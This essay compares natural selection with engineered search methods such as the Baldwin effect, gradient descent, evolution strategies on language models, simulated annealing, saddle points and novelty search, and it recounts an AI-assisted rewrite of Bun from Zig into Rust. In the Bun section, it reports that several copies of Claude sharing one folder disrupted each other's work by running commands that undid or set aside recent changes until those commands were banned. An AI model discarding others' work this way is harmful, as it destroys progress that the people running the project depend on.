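1 + 19 × (trials left over) / 1,000

so one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, one that succeeds on trial 500 has 10.5, and one born with the right network has 20. After success the organism mates, and a child takes its genes up to a random point from one parent and the rest from the other. The more genes an organism has right from birth, the sooner it learns the rest, so selection now rewards partial solutions. In a typical run, version 0 disappears within about 20 generations, as Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, describes.

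Version ? does not disappear but settles at about 45% of the genes, partly because an organism with five ? genes needs only about 32 trials on average to learn the right settings. Such an organism has a fitness of about 19.4, only 3% less than that of an organism with nothing to learn.

Hinton and Nowlan concluded that a learning trial can help the search almost as much as producing a whole new organism, while using far fewer resources. They reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They thought it never could, because mating would break up a good set of 20 genes faster than selection could spread it.

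Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that this reasoning was wrong. When an organism with all 20 right genes mates with a random one, their child has about a 1/19 chance of keeping all 20. But the organism has 20 times the fitness of the others, so it leaves more than one such child on average, and its genotype spreads. In simulations with 1,000 organisms that could not learn, the right genotype took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. In a population of about 10,000, it took over at least 99% of the time.

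The comparison also leaves out the large number of tests that learning involves. A thousand organisms with a thousand trials each make a million tests per generation, about as many as there are possible networks. Santos and colleagues found that 100,000 organisms without learning solved the problem about as fast, with a tenth as many tests. But if a generation lasts equally long in both populations, the learners used a hundredth as many lives, which matters when every life requires a brain's worth of computation. The benefit depends on having enough trials. With 30 genes and still only 1,000 trials, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

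Another weakness of Hinton and Nowlan's example is its fitness landscape. They called the example extreme and unrealistic, and accepted that learning would matter little if natural landscapes already had gentle slopes. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes an earlier model in which the ability to adjust during life sped up evolution on a sharply bounded peak and slowed it on a smoothly rounded one. Learning can slow evolution because it hides genetic differences. If everyone can learn a skill, those born with it have little advantage.

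Learning also requires a way to recognise success, and it helps only with traits that an animal can try out, so it can't help with growing a lens. Houghton found that cooperation can have the same effect as learning. In his simulation, a group of four succeeded if each of the 20 right genes was present in at least one member. The average number of right genes rose quickly from 6 to 16, then slowly towards 20. This effect, too, seems most relevant to behaviour.

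The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that the Baldwin effect lets species pretest designs as individuals explore nearby possibilities. Santos and colleagues called this misleading, partly because more than a century after Baldwin no one had convincing evidence of the effect in nature. Even if the effect is common, the pretesting happens in living animals that are already under selection. Learning gives evolution more information from each life, but no way to predict what a later generation will need.

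### Can evolution learn from the past?

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) use learning theory, the mathematics of how systems use past experience to do better in future, to argue that evolution can learn too. The experience is the series of environments that a lineage has survived, and the lineage learns which kinds of variation to produce as its organisms develop.

Suppose snail-cracking beetles live for a long time where the snails vary in size. Larger snails require a longer jaw and a thicker muscle, and smaller snails favour less of both. A gene that makes the two grow in step will spread, because offspring with only one of the changes do badly. If a species of snail then arrives that is bigger than any the beetles have met, a single mutation can lengthen the jaw and thicken the muscle together, so the population no longer faces a fitness valley.

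*Evolutionary Connectionism* describes a genetic model of this process. Genes that make two traits vary together spread when selection favours both, and genes that make them vary in opposite directions spread when it favours one and opposes the other. This is mathematically the same as a simple form of learning in which a system strengthens the links between things that are rewarded together.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, found something similar in simulations of logic circuits and RNA molecules. They changed the evolutionary goal from time to time, always combining the same smaller goals in different ways. Populations that evolved this way adapted quickly to combinations they had never encountered.

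The ability to adapt to unseen environments looks like foresight, and Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) note in *How evolution learns to generalise* that it seems incompatible with short-sighted selection. They offer an explanation that needs no foresight: if different environments share an underlying structure, selection in the old ones can favour a way of developing that also suits the new ones. Selection may instead favour a quick fix that works only in the old environments, much as a student might memorise the answers to old exams. Much of their work concerns which of these happens.

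Evolution can generalise without planning. The gene that ties jaw to muscle spread because it helped beetles that had already lived, and no part of the process represented the bigger snail. If the next food required a long jaw and a thin muscle, the same gene would be a handicap, and the beetles would first have to lose it. A planner who saw the new food coming could separate the two traits in advance. The evidence for this kind of learning comes largely from models and simulations, so we don't know how much it has sped up evolution in nature. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) goes further and proposes that networks of genes or of species can find some adaptations without natural selection, and that selection may then mainly preserve them. This would be another source of good designs, but it would not let evolution look ahead.

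### Trial and error in the head

The way people think might also make human designers less different from evolution than they seem. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention". A person produces ideas without knowing which will work, tests them against a mental picture of the world, and keeps those that succeed. On this view, foresight is trial and error done in the head. Ideas do not have to be equally likely to count as blind in Campbell's sense.

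One objection to Campbell's view is that good designers rarely try random ideas. A programmer does not type characters at random, and a chess master considers only a few promising moves. Campbell answered that the knowledge which narrows the choice came from earlier trial and error by the same person, other people or their evolving ancestors. This makes his view hard to refute, since he can explain any successful shortcut as the result of trials that nobody observed.

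If Campbell is right, humans have no special ability to see a solution before searching for it, but engineers keep most of their advantages over evolution. They can consider designs that would not survive, such as a beetle with half a jaw. An idea that takes ten seconds to consider uses about 10¹⁶ FLOP at the rate assumed for the human brain, while a 25-year life uses 80 million times as much. This comparison leaves out the years of learning that made the idea possible, but people can use that learning for all the ideas they ever have. They can also change many parts of an imagined design at once, write down failures, return to earlier ideas and tell others what they found.

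Mental trials are only as good as the thinker's picture of the world. An engineer who misjudges the strength of a snail's shell may design a beetle that goes hungry, while selection tests real beetles on real snails. One reader of Yudkowsky's post argued that rational thought beats evolution only when it has enough knowledge, and that an evolutionary search may be the best choice where that knowledge is missing and hard to get.

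## Which of the three handicaps do engineered optimizers escape?

Engineers often have to search as well. Nobody knows how to write down the billions of numbers that make a language model work, so its developers find them with an automated search. But they can choose how that search works. With the right tools, it can get more information from each test than selection does, pass through designs that don't work, and return to earlier designs. Each tool has drawbacks, including some of the problems evolution has.

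### A derivative for every parameter

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Its parameters are the multipliers in that calculation. Training is a search for parameters that make the error small. The error measures how far the outputs are from the right answers.

Natural selection scores each organism as a whole, which doesn't show which genes helped. Gradient descent computes a derivative for every parameter, which shows how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then changes all the parameters a little in the directions that lower the error.

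Backpropagation finds these derivatives with little computation. Suppose one layer of a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, with a parameter for each pair, a million in all. To run the layer, the computer multiplies each parameter by its input and stores the inputs. After the last layer, it compares the network's output with the right answer and works backwards. Once it knows how the error depends on each of this layer's outputs, it finds each parameter's derivative by multiplying the derivative for its output by its stored input. One more multiplication per parameter gives the derivatives for the layer's inputs. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the computer can repeat the procedure there.

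Backpropagation takes one multiplication per parameter in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. For a model with a million parameters, it computes all million derivatives with about three times the computation of a single forward run. Changing the parameters one at a time and measuring the error would take a million and one runs.

Backpropagation needs enough memory to store each layer's inputs until the backward pass, and an error that changes smoothly with the parameters. The error in predicting the next word changes smoothly because the network gives every possible word a probability, but a finished answer is either right or wrong, with no values in between.

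### Halving the distance in a bowl

The advantage of derivatives grows with the number of parameters. Suppose there are d parameters and the error is the square of their distance from the best values. With two parameters, this landscape is a round bowl. We can compare gradient descent on it with a simple imitation of selection, which adds a small random number to each parameter and keeps the changes only if the error falls.

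In many dimensions, a random step goes almost entirely sideways, because only one direction leads to the centre. Call the distance to the centre R, and let the random numbers have a standard deviation of cR/d. The squared distance after the step is then about

R² × (1 − 2cz/d + c²/d)

where z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The term with z is movement towards the centre or away from it, and the term with c² is the sideways movement. A step helps only if z is greater than c/2, so large steps rarely help, while small ones achieve little. The best compromise is a c of about 1.2. Then 27% of mutations help, and the average test, including the failures, shortens the distance by a fraction of about 0.2/d.

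At that rate, halving the distance takes about 3.4d tests. A network with 1,000 parameters needs 3,400 tests, and one with seven billion needs 24 billion.

In a round bowl, gradient descent can halve the distance to the centre in one step, because the steepest way down leads straight there. The step takes about as much computation as three tests, whatever the number of parameters. But real landscapes are rarely round. If the bowl curves 100 times more sharply in some directions than in others, gradient descent may need about 35 steps to do the same, since a step long enough for the gentle directions overshoots in the sharp ones. Random mutation also searches more slowly in such a bowl.

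### Learning from failed mutations

The search that keeps only helpful mutations is the oldest form of evolution strategies, which Ingo Rechenberg described in 1965. Modern versions test N random perturbations of a parent and use all the scores:

new parameters = old parameters + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_N ε_N)

Each ε is a perturbation with one random number for each parameter. Its Z is the number of standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average, and α sets the size of the update. A perturbation that scores below average has a negative Z, so it pushes the update in the opposite direction. In nature, a harmful new mutation usually disappears without pushing the next generation the other way.

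In the round bowl, this method halves the distance in about 1.4d tests if N is much smaller than d. That is 2.5 times fewer tests than before, but the count still grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI, revived the idea. They trained networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with results comparable to those of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Later papers give different figures for their population size. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives a maximum of 1,440, while *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives 10,000. Networks trained this way had at most a few million parameters, and researchers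 generally assumed the method couldn't handle billions.

Qiu and colleagues showed that it could by fine-tuning language models, that is, continuing to train models that already worked. They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers, for example 24 from 2, 5 and 14. With only 30 perturbations per update, the method raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, gained 18 and 21 points from the same number of training examples. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, went from 0.1% to 14.4%, while neither standard method got it above 0.5%.

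The calculation for the bowl doesn't rule this out, because reinforcement learning has no exact derivative of the reward on this task either. It uses backpropagation to make particular answers more likely, but the choice of answers is based on a limited sample of scores. The size of the gap also depends on the model and task. Given the same hardware and time, Sarkar and colleagues beat GRPO on Countdown by 35% to 23% with a model of another type. When they fine-tuned models from the Qwen family, their results were similar to GRPO's. Four of Qiu and colleagues' seven models belong to that family.

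### Why 30 tests can be enough

It is still surprising that 30 tests per update are enough for billions of parameters. A typical run in later work took 500 updates, or 15,000 tests, on a model with seven billion parameters. In a round bowl with that many dimensions, 15,000 tests would move the search about a millionth of the way to the centre.

One possible explanation is that few of the dimensions matter. If only 1,000 directions affected the score, about 1,400 tests would halve the distance, however many parameters the model had. Qiu and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They base it on earlier research, which found that people can fine-tune language models well by adjusting relatively few numbers. If they are right, the bowl exaggerates the advantage of gradient descent in fine-tuning, because the relevant d is much smaller than the number of parameters.

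In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that for long stretches of training, all 30 perturbed models scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. They saw this in two language models and in a small image-recognition network of 60,000 parameters that they trained from scratch.

The scores still contain information because random perturbations in billions of dimensions all have nearly the same length. The landscape curves downward around a good model, and this curvature lowers each perturbation's score by nearly the same amount. The scores therefore differ mostly because some perturbations happen to point further uphill than others. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing 300 perturbations at several sizes. Directions that did relatively well at a large size also tended to do well at a small one, where some of them beat the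 parent.

The update then moves a much shorter distance than the perturbations did, about 11 times shorter with Dailey and colleagues' settings. Since the penalty grows roughly with the square of the distance, the update incurs only about 1/120 of it. By their formula, the sideways part of the update is still √(d/N) times as long as the useful part, or about 15,000 times for seven billion parameters and 30 tests. The update produces a net gain only because the sideways part does so little harm.

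Averaging the perturbations also matters. When Dailey and colleagues took a small step toward only the best of the 30, the model improved, but less than with the weighted average. Smaller perturbations produced more offspring that beat the parent, but the training run went worse. Selection among living organisms can't use this method, because there is nothing to select when every mutant is worse than its parent.

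### A good place to start

Evolution strategies work on language models partly because gradient descent has already done most of the training. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that many small changes to a large pretrained model's weights improve it at particular tasks. They made 5,000 random perturbations of a model, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by voting. This mostly matched PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies for the same training computation, but answering a question takes 50 times as much computation. The share of perturbations that helped rose with model size, across models of half a billion to 32 billion parameters.

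In small or untrained networks, by contrast, good solutions were so rare that finding them took a structured search such as gradient descent. Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern with a small network that continues curves. Some random changes helped it continue a straight line after it had trained on many kinds of curves, but none did without that pretraining. Earlier learning made random changes more useful, much as past selection did in the beetles by tying jaw length to muscle size.

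Some of the apparent gains are luck or formatting. Gan and Isola found that part of the improvement came from putting answers in the expected format rather than from better reasoning, though the same was true of some standard methods. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats their search with 300 perturbations on school maths problems, then tests the best 20 on different problems. On average, only a fifth of these still helped, and in six of 18 models none did.

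Sarkar and colleagues tried the harder case of training a language model from scratch, but first had to reduce the computation each test needed. Fully perturbing a layer with a million parameters takes a million random numbers. They instead multiplied a column of 1,000 random numbers by a row of 1,000, which takes only 2,000. All the candidates also share the main calculation. These changes made training more than a hundred times faster for large populations.

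A small model trained by evolution strategies with a population of 1,048,576 predicted text slightly better than a similar-sized model trained by backpropagation, at 3.40 bits per character against 3.58 (lower is better). A population of two did much worse. Training with the large population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation. The models also had different designs, and the one trained by backpropagation used plain gradient descent rather than the improved versions that developers normally use. The result therefore shows that evolution strategies can train such a model, but gives only a rough idea of how much extra computation is needed without derivatives.

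Researchers are still working out how many tests fine-tuning needs. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with half a billion parameters got worse late in training with populations of 8 or 16, but kept improving with 32 or 64. With larger models, populations of 16 to 64 gave similar results. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, blame many failures of small populations on the way the method rescales scores. With two perturbations, rescaling turns any difference in score, however small, into +1 and −1, so an accidental difference moves the model as far as a real one. When they switched rescaling off, a population of two was enough to improve several models, though they don't claim that it always is. Testing is also becoming more efficient. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*,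 changed Sarkar and colleagues' method to test each direction once instead of twice, and did better in 11 of 14 comparisons with equal running time.

### Ending a test early

Engineers can also stop testing a candidate early if it looks bad. One method, successive halving, starts many candidates on a small budget each, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for each remaining candidate and repeats.

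Suppose an engineer wants to compare 64 settings for a training run that takes 64 hours. Running all of them in full takes 4,096 hours of computing. With successive halving, all 64 run for one hour, the best 32 continue to two hours, the best 16 to four, and so on until a single run reaches 64 hours. This takes 256 hours, a sixteenth as much. But the method is likely to drop a setting that starts slowly in the first few rounds, even if it would have finished best.

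Natural selection also ends some tests early. An embryo with a severe defect often dies within days, using few of its mother's resources. But an animal that survives has to live long enough to breed before its offspring can count toward its fitness, and nothing ends the test early because the animal looks unpromising.

Recent training methods combine this kind of selection with learning. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), language models train side by side while selection replaces some of them and mutation changes their training settings. After 66 hours, the best model in a population of 16 solved 81.0% of a set of test puzzles, compared with 79.4% for the best in a population of eight.

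### Networks that don't have to work yet

A neural network in training doesn't have to survive. Its parameters start as random numbers, and a language model in this state gives every word nearly the same chance of coming next. It stays useless for some time, which does no harm because the developers need only the final version to work.

Gradient descent still has a weaker form of the constraint. Each step follows the local slope of the error, so the search can stop at a local optimum. But measuring the error on a small random sample of the data loosens the constraint, because many steps then deviate slightly from the slope for the full data.

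Other methods accept worse designs on purpose. The best known is simulated annealing, which Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi of IBM published in 1983. It takes its name from the slow cooling that removes defects from metal. The program proposes a random change and always accepts it if the design improves. If the design gets worse by an amount D, the program accepts the change with probability

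e^(−D/T)

where T is called the temperature. At a high temperature the search wanders almost freely, and as the engineer lowers T it settles into a good design.

We can run it on the snail-cracking beetle. The old beetle has a fitness of 1.00, the long jaw alone 0.98, the thick muscle alone 0.97, and the snail-cracker, which has both, 1.10. The program picks one of the two genes at random for each test. When it tests a change to the old beetle at a temperature of 0.02, it accepts a long jaw 37% of the time and a thick muscle 22% of the time. From either of these, the next test leads to the snail-cracker half the time and back to the old beetle otherwise. The program finds the snail-cracker after about nine tests on average. It then leaves the snail-cracker about once in 500 tests, and halving the temperature reduces that to once in 240,000.

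At the mutation rate used in the earlier examples, a million real beetles would take about 600 million generations to make the same change. The comparison favors annealing, because it has only two genes to try here, while nearly all mutations in a beetle affect something else.

Annealing is also worse than a large population at crossing deep valleys. The chance of accepting a loss shrinks exponentially as the loss grows, so at a temperature of 0.02 the program accepts a loss of 0.2 only once in 22,000 attempts. In a large population, the wait to cross a valley grows only in proportion to the loss. Engineers can raise the temperature, but then the search leaves good designs more easily, and cooling slowly enough to avoid this can take a very long time.

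### Saved copies

Developers who train a large network regularly save a checkpoint, which contains the parameters and the other numbers needed to resume training. For a model with seven billion parameters, a checkpoint can take about 84 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. If a machine fails or the error suddenly jumps, the developers load the last good checkpoint and lose only the work done since. When the error ran out of control while Meta's engineers were training the language model OPT-175B in 2021 and 2022, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with smaller steps.

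Engineers also don't have to use the last version of a model. Sarkar and colleagues tested one model's checkpoints, the versions saved during training, on a mathematics competition and kept the best. Lenski's frozen samples of *E. coli* likewise preserve earlier versions of the bacteria.

An engineer can also restart a search from a new random starting point, whereas a new species inherits its starting point from its ancestors. If each run has a one in ten chance of finding a good design, 22 independent runs have a 90% chance of finding at least one. The computation for the failed runs is affordable for small networks, but few developers can pay for the largest training runs several times.

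Some programs routinely return to earlier states. One is Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber published in 2019. It learned to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must cross a room full of traps before scoring. Earlier programs explored by acting partly at random, and most died before reaching anything new.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, each with a saved copy of the game. It picks one of these, favouring those it has rarely visited, loads the copy and explores from there with random moves. When it reaches a new situation, or an old one by a better route, it saves that too. It therefore has to survive a dangerous crossing only once, because later attempts can start from the far side. Its average score was above 43,000, almost four times the previous best.

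This works only where one can save and reload the world, as in a video game. The winning sequence of moves also fails if the game behaves slightly differently, so the researchers then trained a network to imitate it under random disturbances. In a 2021 version, the program learned to play its way back to promising situations instead of loading them, which is slower but depends less on saved games. Later researchers had a language model choose which situations to return to.

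A program that plans can avoid a mistake instead of reloading a saved state to undo it. A chess program that considers giving up its queen plays out the likely replies in memory and can reject the move without losing a piece. It can also accept a bad position for several moves because its search has found a better one that follows, which natural selection cannot do.

A plan made in simulation is only as reliable as the simulation. Chess can be simulated exactly, but a simulated robot doesn't slip quite the way a real one does, and such errors accumulate. If each simulated step independently has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step plan has a 37% chance of being right throughout.

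### Do engineers really jump?

Engineers can also skip much of the search by working out what they want to build. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level abilities across most tasks), points out that nobody built an aircraft by breeding generations of random flying machines. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds, and others worked out the principles of flight. The essay argues that automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises objects in photographs. In its view, search suits learning algorithms badly, because they follow fairly simple principles and each test can take weeks on a supercomputer. An engineer who evolved learning algorithms would therefore be slowed by long tests, as evolution is.

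The essay was written after GPT-3, and its claim that humans had invented every known learning algorithm is now out of date. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a reinforcement-learning rule found by automated search that outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari games. But people still designed the search and the networks that used the rule.

Engineers who understand a design should be able to move directly to a distant one, as Dawkins's jet-engine designers did. The recent rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, shows how far this is true. Bun consisted of about 535,000 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many crashes and leaks. Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he moved it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

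Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude at the same time. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he had reason to present the project favourably. There is some outside evidence that the result works. The programmer Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun, containing the names of 563 Rust files, in the copy of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code on his own computer.

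Sumner replaced all of Bun at once. Replacing it piece by piece would have kept the program working at every stage, but it would have required a lot of temporary code to connect the two languages. After a trial with three files, the copies of Claude translated all 1,448, but none of the translated code worked. Once Sumner had sorted out how the parts depended on one another, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The copies fixed those, but the program then crashed as soon as it started.

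No species could have changed the way Bun did. The new version did not work for days, and all its parts had changed at once, as if a beetle had gained a new jaw, new muscles and new legs in one generation. These failures were tolerable because the old version kept serving users, just as one copy of a duplicated gene can keep doing its job while the other changes.

After the jump, the work became a gradual climb. The copies of Claude used the list of compiler errors to decide what to fix next, and each correction shortened it. Then Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million separate checks, became the score. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Eleven days after the start, all the tests passed on all six kinds of computer that Bun supports, and Sumner replaced the old version in the main copy of the code. The program didn't have to work at every stage,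 but the team could always measure how far it was from working.

The jump was also shorter than it looks. The team copied the old design file by file and left improvements for later, so the new Bun kept the old structure and at least one old bug. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a line that always runs in Zig was missing from the finished Rust program, because Rust removes that kind of check before release. Unlike natural selection, which acts on anything that affects survival, a test suite covers only what the people who wrote it thought to check.

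Returning to earlier versions caused trouble too. Early on, several copies of Claude shared one folder, and some disrupted the others' work by running commands that undo or set aside recent changes. Sumner banned those commands. A population of programs that share one design can't each return to an earlier version of it.

Most software doesn't change this way. Sumner writes that rewrites have historically been a terrible idea, and estimates that this one would have taken three engineers a year, during which they couldn't have fixed any bugs. Teams therefore usually change a working program in small steps and test it after each, which is close to the strict rule Dawkins imposed on his aircraft. They do this to save money, and can make a larger jump when it becomes cheap enough. This rewrite cost about $165,000 at the usual prices for the model.

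The table shows what engineers still pay for each of these tools.

| Handicap | Tool | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tests | Backpropagation | Memory, and an error that changes smoothly |
| Slow tests | Evolution strategies | Tests grow with the number of directions that matter |
| Slow tests | Successive halving | Loses designs that start slowly |
| Viable intermediates | Training before use | Each step still follows the local slope |
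| Viable intermediates | Simulated annealing | Slow cooling, and long waits at deep valleys |
| Viable intermediates | Replacing everything at once | A long repair, and faults that the tests miss |
| No way back | Checkpoints | Storage, and the work since the last copy |
| No way back | Random restarts | The computation of every failed run |
| No way back | Go-Explore's saved states | A world that one can save and reload |
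| No foresight | Planning in a simulator | Errors in the simulator, which add up |

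## Where do engineered optimizers get stuck or have to wait in the same way?

Apart from sampling noise, gradient descent moves downhill on the error, so a local optimum should stop it just as it stops evolution. Researchers long feared that large neural networks had countless local optima, most of them far worse than the best solution. Large networks trained well anyway, partly because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

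### Saddle points

At a local optimum the error rises in every direction. At a saddle point the slope is also zero, but the error rises in some directions and falls in others, as at the top of a mountain pass. Suppose a network has 20 parameters, and wherever the slope is zero, the error is equally likely to curve up or down along each of 20 independent directions. Then only about one in a million such points is a local optimum. With 1,000 directions, the chance is about one in 10³⁰¹.

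Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points are a bigger obstacle to training than poor local optima. Physicists had found that in random error functions with many parameters, the higher the error at a level point, the larger the share of directions that lead down from it. A level point with a high error therefore almost always has a way down, and nearly all true local optima have errors close to the lowest possible. On the random genetic landscapes described earlier, the chance that a genotype is a peak shrinks far more slowly as the number of neighbours grows than the chance that a high-error level point is a local optimum does as the number of parameters grows.

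A network's error is not a random function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network that recognised shrunken images. They searched for level points, measured the curvature at each, and found the predicted relationship between error and downward directions. The network had a single hidden layer, so this is only modest evidence about today's networks.

Saddle points still cause delays, because the slope near one is gentle and gradient descent therefore takes small steps. If each step increases the distance from the saddle by 0.1%, a thousandfold increase takes about 6,900 steps. The error hardly changes during that time, so the run appears to have reached a local optimum. In one well-studied case, a network's hidden units, which each compute one output of an inner layer, may all compute nearly the same thing early in training. The error then stays on a plateau until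 they begin to differ.

### A bend between two networks

Two training runs that start from different random numbers end at different networks, and these long looked like isolated optima. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of image-recognition networks in this way. Halfway along the straight line between the two networks in a pair, where every parameter is the average of the two, one type of network got 90% of test images wrong. That is no better than guessing among the ten image categories.

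They then looked for a way round by putting a bend in the middle of the line. They repeatedly picked a random point on the bent path and moved the bend to lower the error there. This produced a path of two straight pieces along which the error stayed almost constant. The networks along the path differ enough that combining the predictions of one endpoint with those of a network 40% of the way along worked as well as combining the two endpoints. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found multidimensional regions of low error that connect many separately trained networks.

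In genetic terms, the straight path between two trained networks crosses a deep fitness valley, while the curved path goes around it without losing fitness. This is good evidence that well-trained networks are connected through other good networks. It is weaker evidence about how a bad network becomes a good one, because the researchers already had both trained networks when they looked for the path.

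Gan and Isola (2026) provide more direct evidence on this question. They found that random changes improve large pretrained models far more often than small or untrained ones. Dailey and colleagues (2026) caution that a model can look as if it sits on a peak when tested with large random changes, but can still have a slope that smaller steps can follow.

### Small networks and secret positions

Small networks do get stuck, and a simple example shows why size helps. Suppose a network with two hidden units must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each unit multiplies each input by its own parameter, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if not. A network needs at least two such units to solve the task, so this one has just enough.

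If both of a unit's parameters start out negative, which happens a quarter of the time, its output is zero for every input. A slight change to the parameters leaves the output at zero, so their derivatives are all zero and gradient descent never changes them. With two hidden units, at least one starts this way in 44% of runs, and all of those runs fail. With 20 hidden units, only about one run in 18 billion starts with fewer than two usable units.

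Extra units don't help with every task. One example is telling whether a string of 100 random bits has an odd number of 1s in ten secret positions. A rule that uses only nine of those positions is no better than guessing, so no partial solution lowers the error. Hinton and Nowlan's task of setting 20 connections was similar, because a partly correct setting earned no credit.

Derivatives are almost useless here because there are 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, and the labels for any two of these choices are uncorrelated. A network's output therefore can't resemble many of them at once, and neither can its derivatives. Averaged over all the choices, the secret affects a starting derivative by at most about one part in four million. Detecting an effect that small takes on the order of 17 trillion examples. With three secret positions out of 30, there are only 4,060 choices,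 and a network can learn the task, though the error may stay flat for a long time before it suddenly drops.

Text is a much easier landscape. A model that has learned only which words are common predicts better than one that guesses at random, and each further pattern it learns lowers the error. Gradient descent does well on language for the same reason that selection could build an eye: each intermediate stage is an improvement. Tasks with a single pass or fail at the end look more like the secret positions.

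### When the score points the wrong way

An engineer can also accidentally create a valley by choosing a score that falls on the way to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. A robot's fitness depended on its straight-line distance from the goal when it finished, with closer robots scoring higher. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, so robots that drove into them scored well, while robots on the right route scored much worse until they were nearly there. In 40 runs of up to 250,000 tests each, this method solved the maze three times. Assigning scores at random solved it four times.

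Another version of the program ignored the goal. It kept an archive of places where earlier robots had finished, and gave high scores to robots that finished far from all of those places and from the rest of the population. This novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, after about 35,000 tests on average. On an easier maze both methods always succeeded, but novelty search took about 18,000 tests and selection for closeness to the goal took about 56,000. Novelty search probably does better because, once robots have filled a dead end, finishing there again gets a low score, so selection favours those that get out.

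Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search usually failed when they removed two of the maze's outer walls. It solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100. Robots could always finish somewhere new outside the maze without learning to navigate its corridors. The score included some knowledge of the task, because the experimenters chose to compare finishing positions and the task was to reach a position. But recording each robot's position 200 times during a test, which allowed a vastly larger range of possible behaviour, did not significantly slow the search.

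The valley in the hard maze came from the way the score measured distance. A score that measured distance along the corridors would have led directly to the goal, but nobody can write that score without knowing the way through. Toffoli made the same point about evolving a camera. Still, an engineer who suspects that a score is misleading can replace it, while a population of beetles can't choose the conditions that determine which beetles survive.

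### Networks that stop learning

Developers often continue training a network they already have, and they can get stuck this way too. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of small tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart pictures of two things, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder. The networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly in the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, and sometimes worse. Forgetting earlier tasks was not the cause, because each test covered only the task the network had just practised.

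The same thing happened in reinforcement learning, even when the task never changed. A simulated robot shaped like an ant learned to walk with the standard method, PPO. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed every time.

Most of the units in these networks had gone dormant, much like the dead units in the example with two inputs, and the networks had lost much of their variety. Dohare and colleagues repaired this with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random parameters. They concluded that gradient descent needs a random component to keep learning. Their results for the pictures weaken this claim, because a simple penalty on large parameters, which adds no randomness, also kept the networks learning for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty helped the ant less, since it made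 the parameters too small for the robot to commit to a good way of walking, and combining it with continual backpropagation worked better.

Like the hormone receptor that could not easily regain its old function, these networks were limited by the changes they had accumulated. But engineers can start again. Dohare and colleagues write that when a lot of new data arrives, developers most commonly discard the old network and train a new one on all the data, old and new. The new network can also be more accurate. When categories of pictures arrived five at a time, a network trained on them as they came ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 categories.

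Retraining a large language model from scratch costs millions of dollars, so a cure for plasticity loss would be worth a lot. It is hard to establish how badly such models suffer from it. Dohare and colleagues judged a systematic study impossible at that size, because it would take a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as training one network.

### One bit for a million words

In natural selection, each result takes a lifetime to arrive and is mostly luck. Reinforcement learning on long tasks has a similar problem. A language model may work on a program for hours, and the only signal at the end may be whether the program passes its tests.

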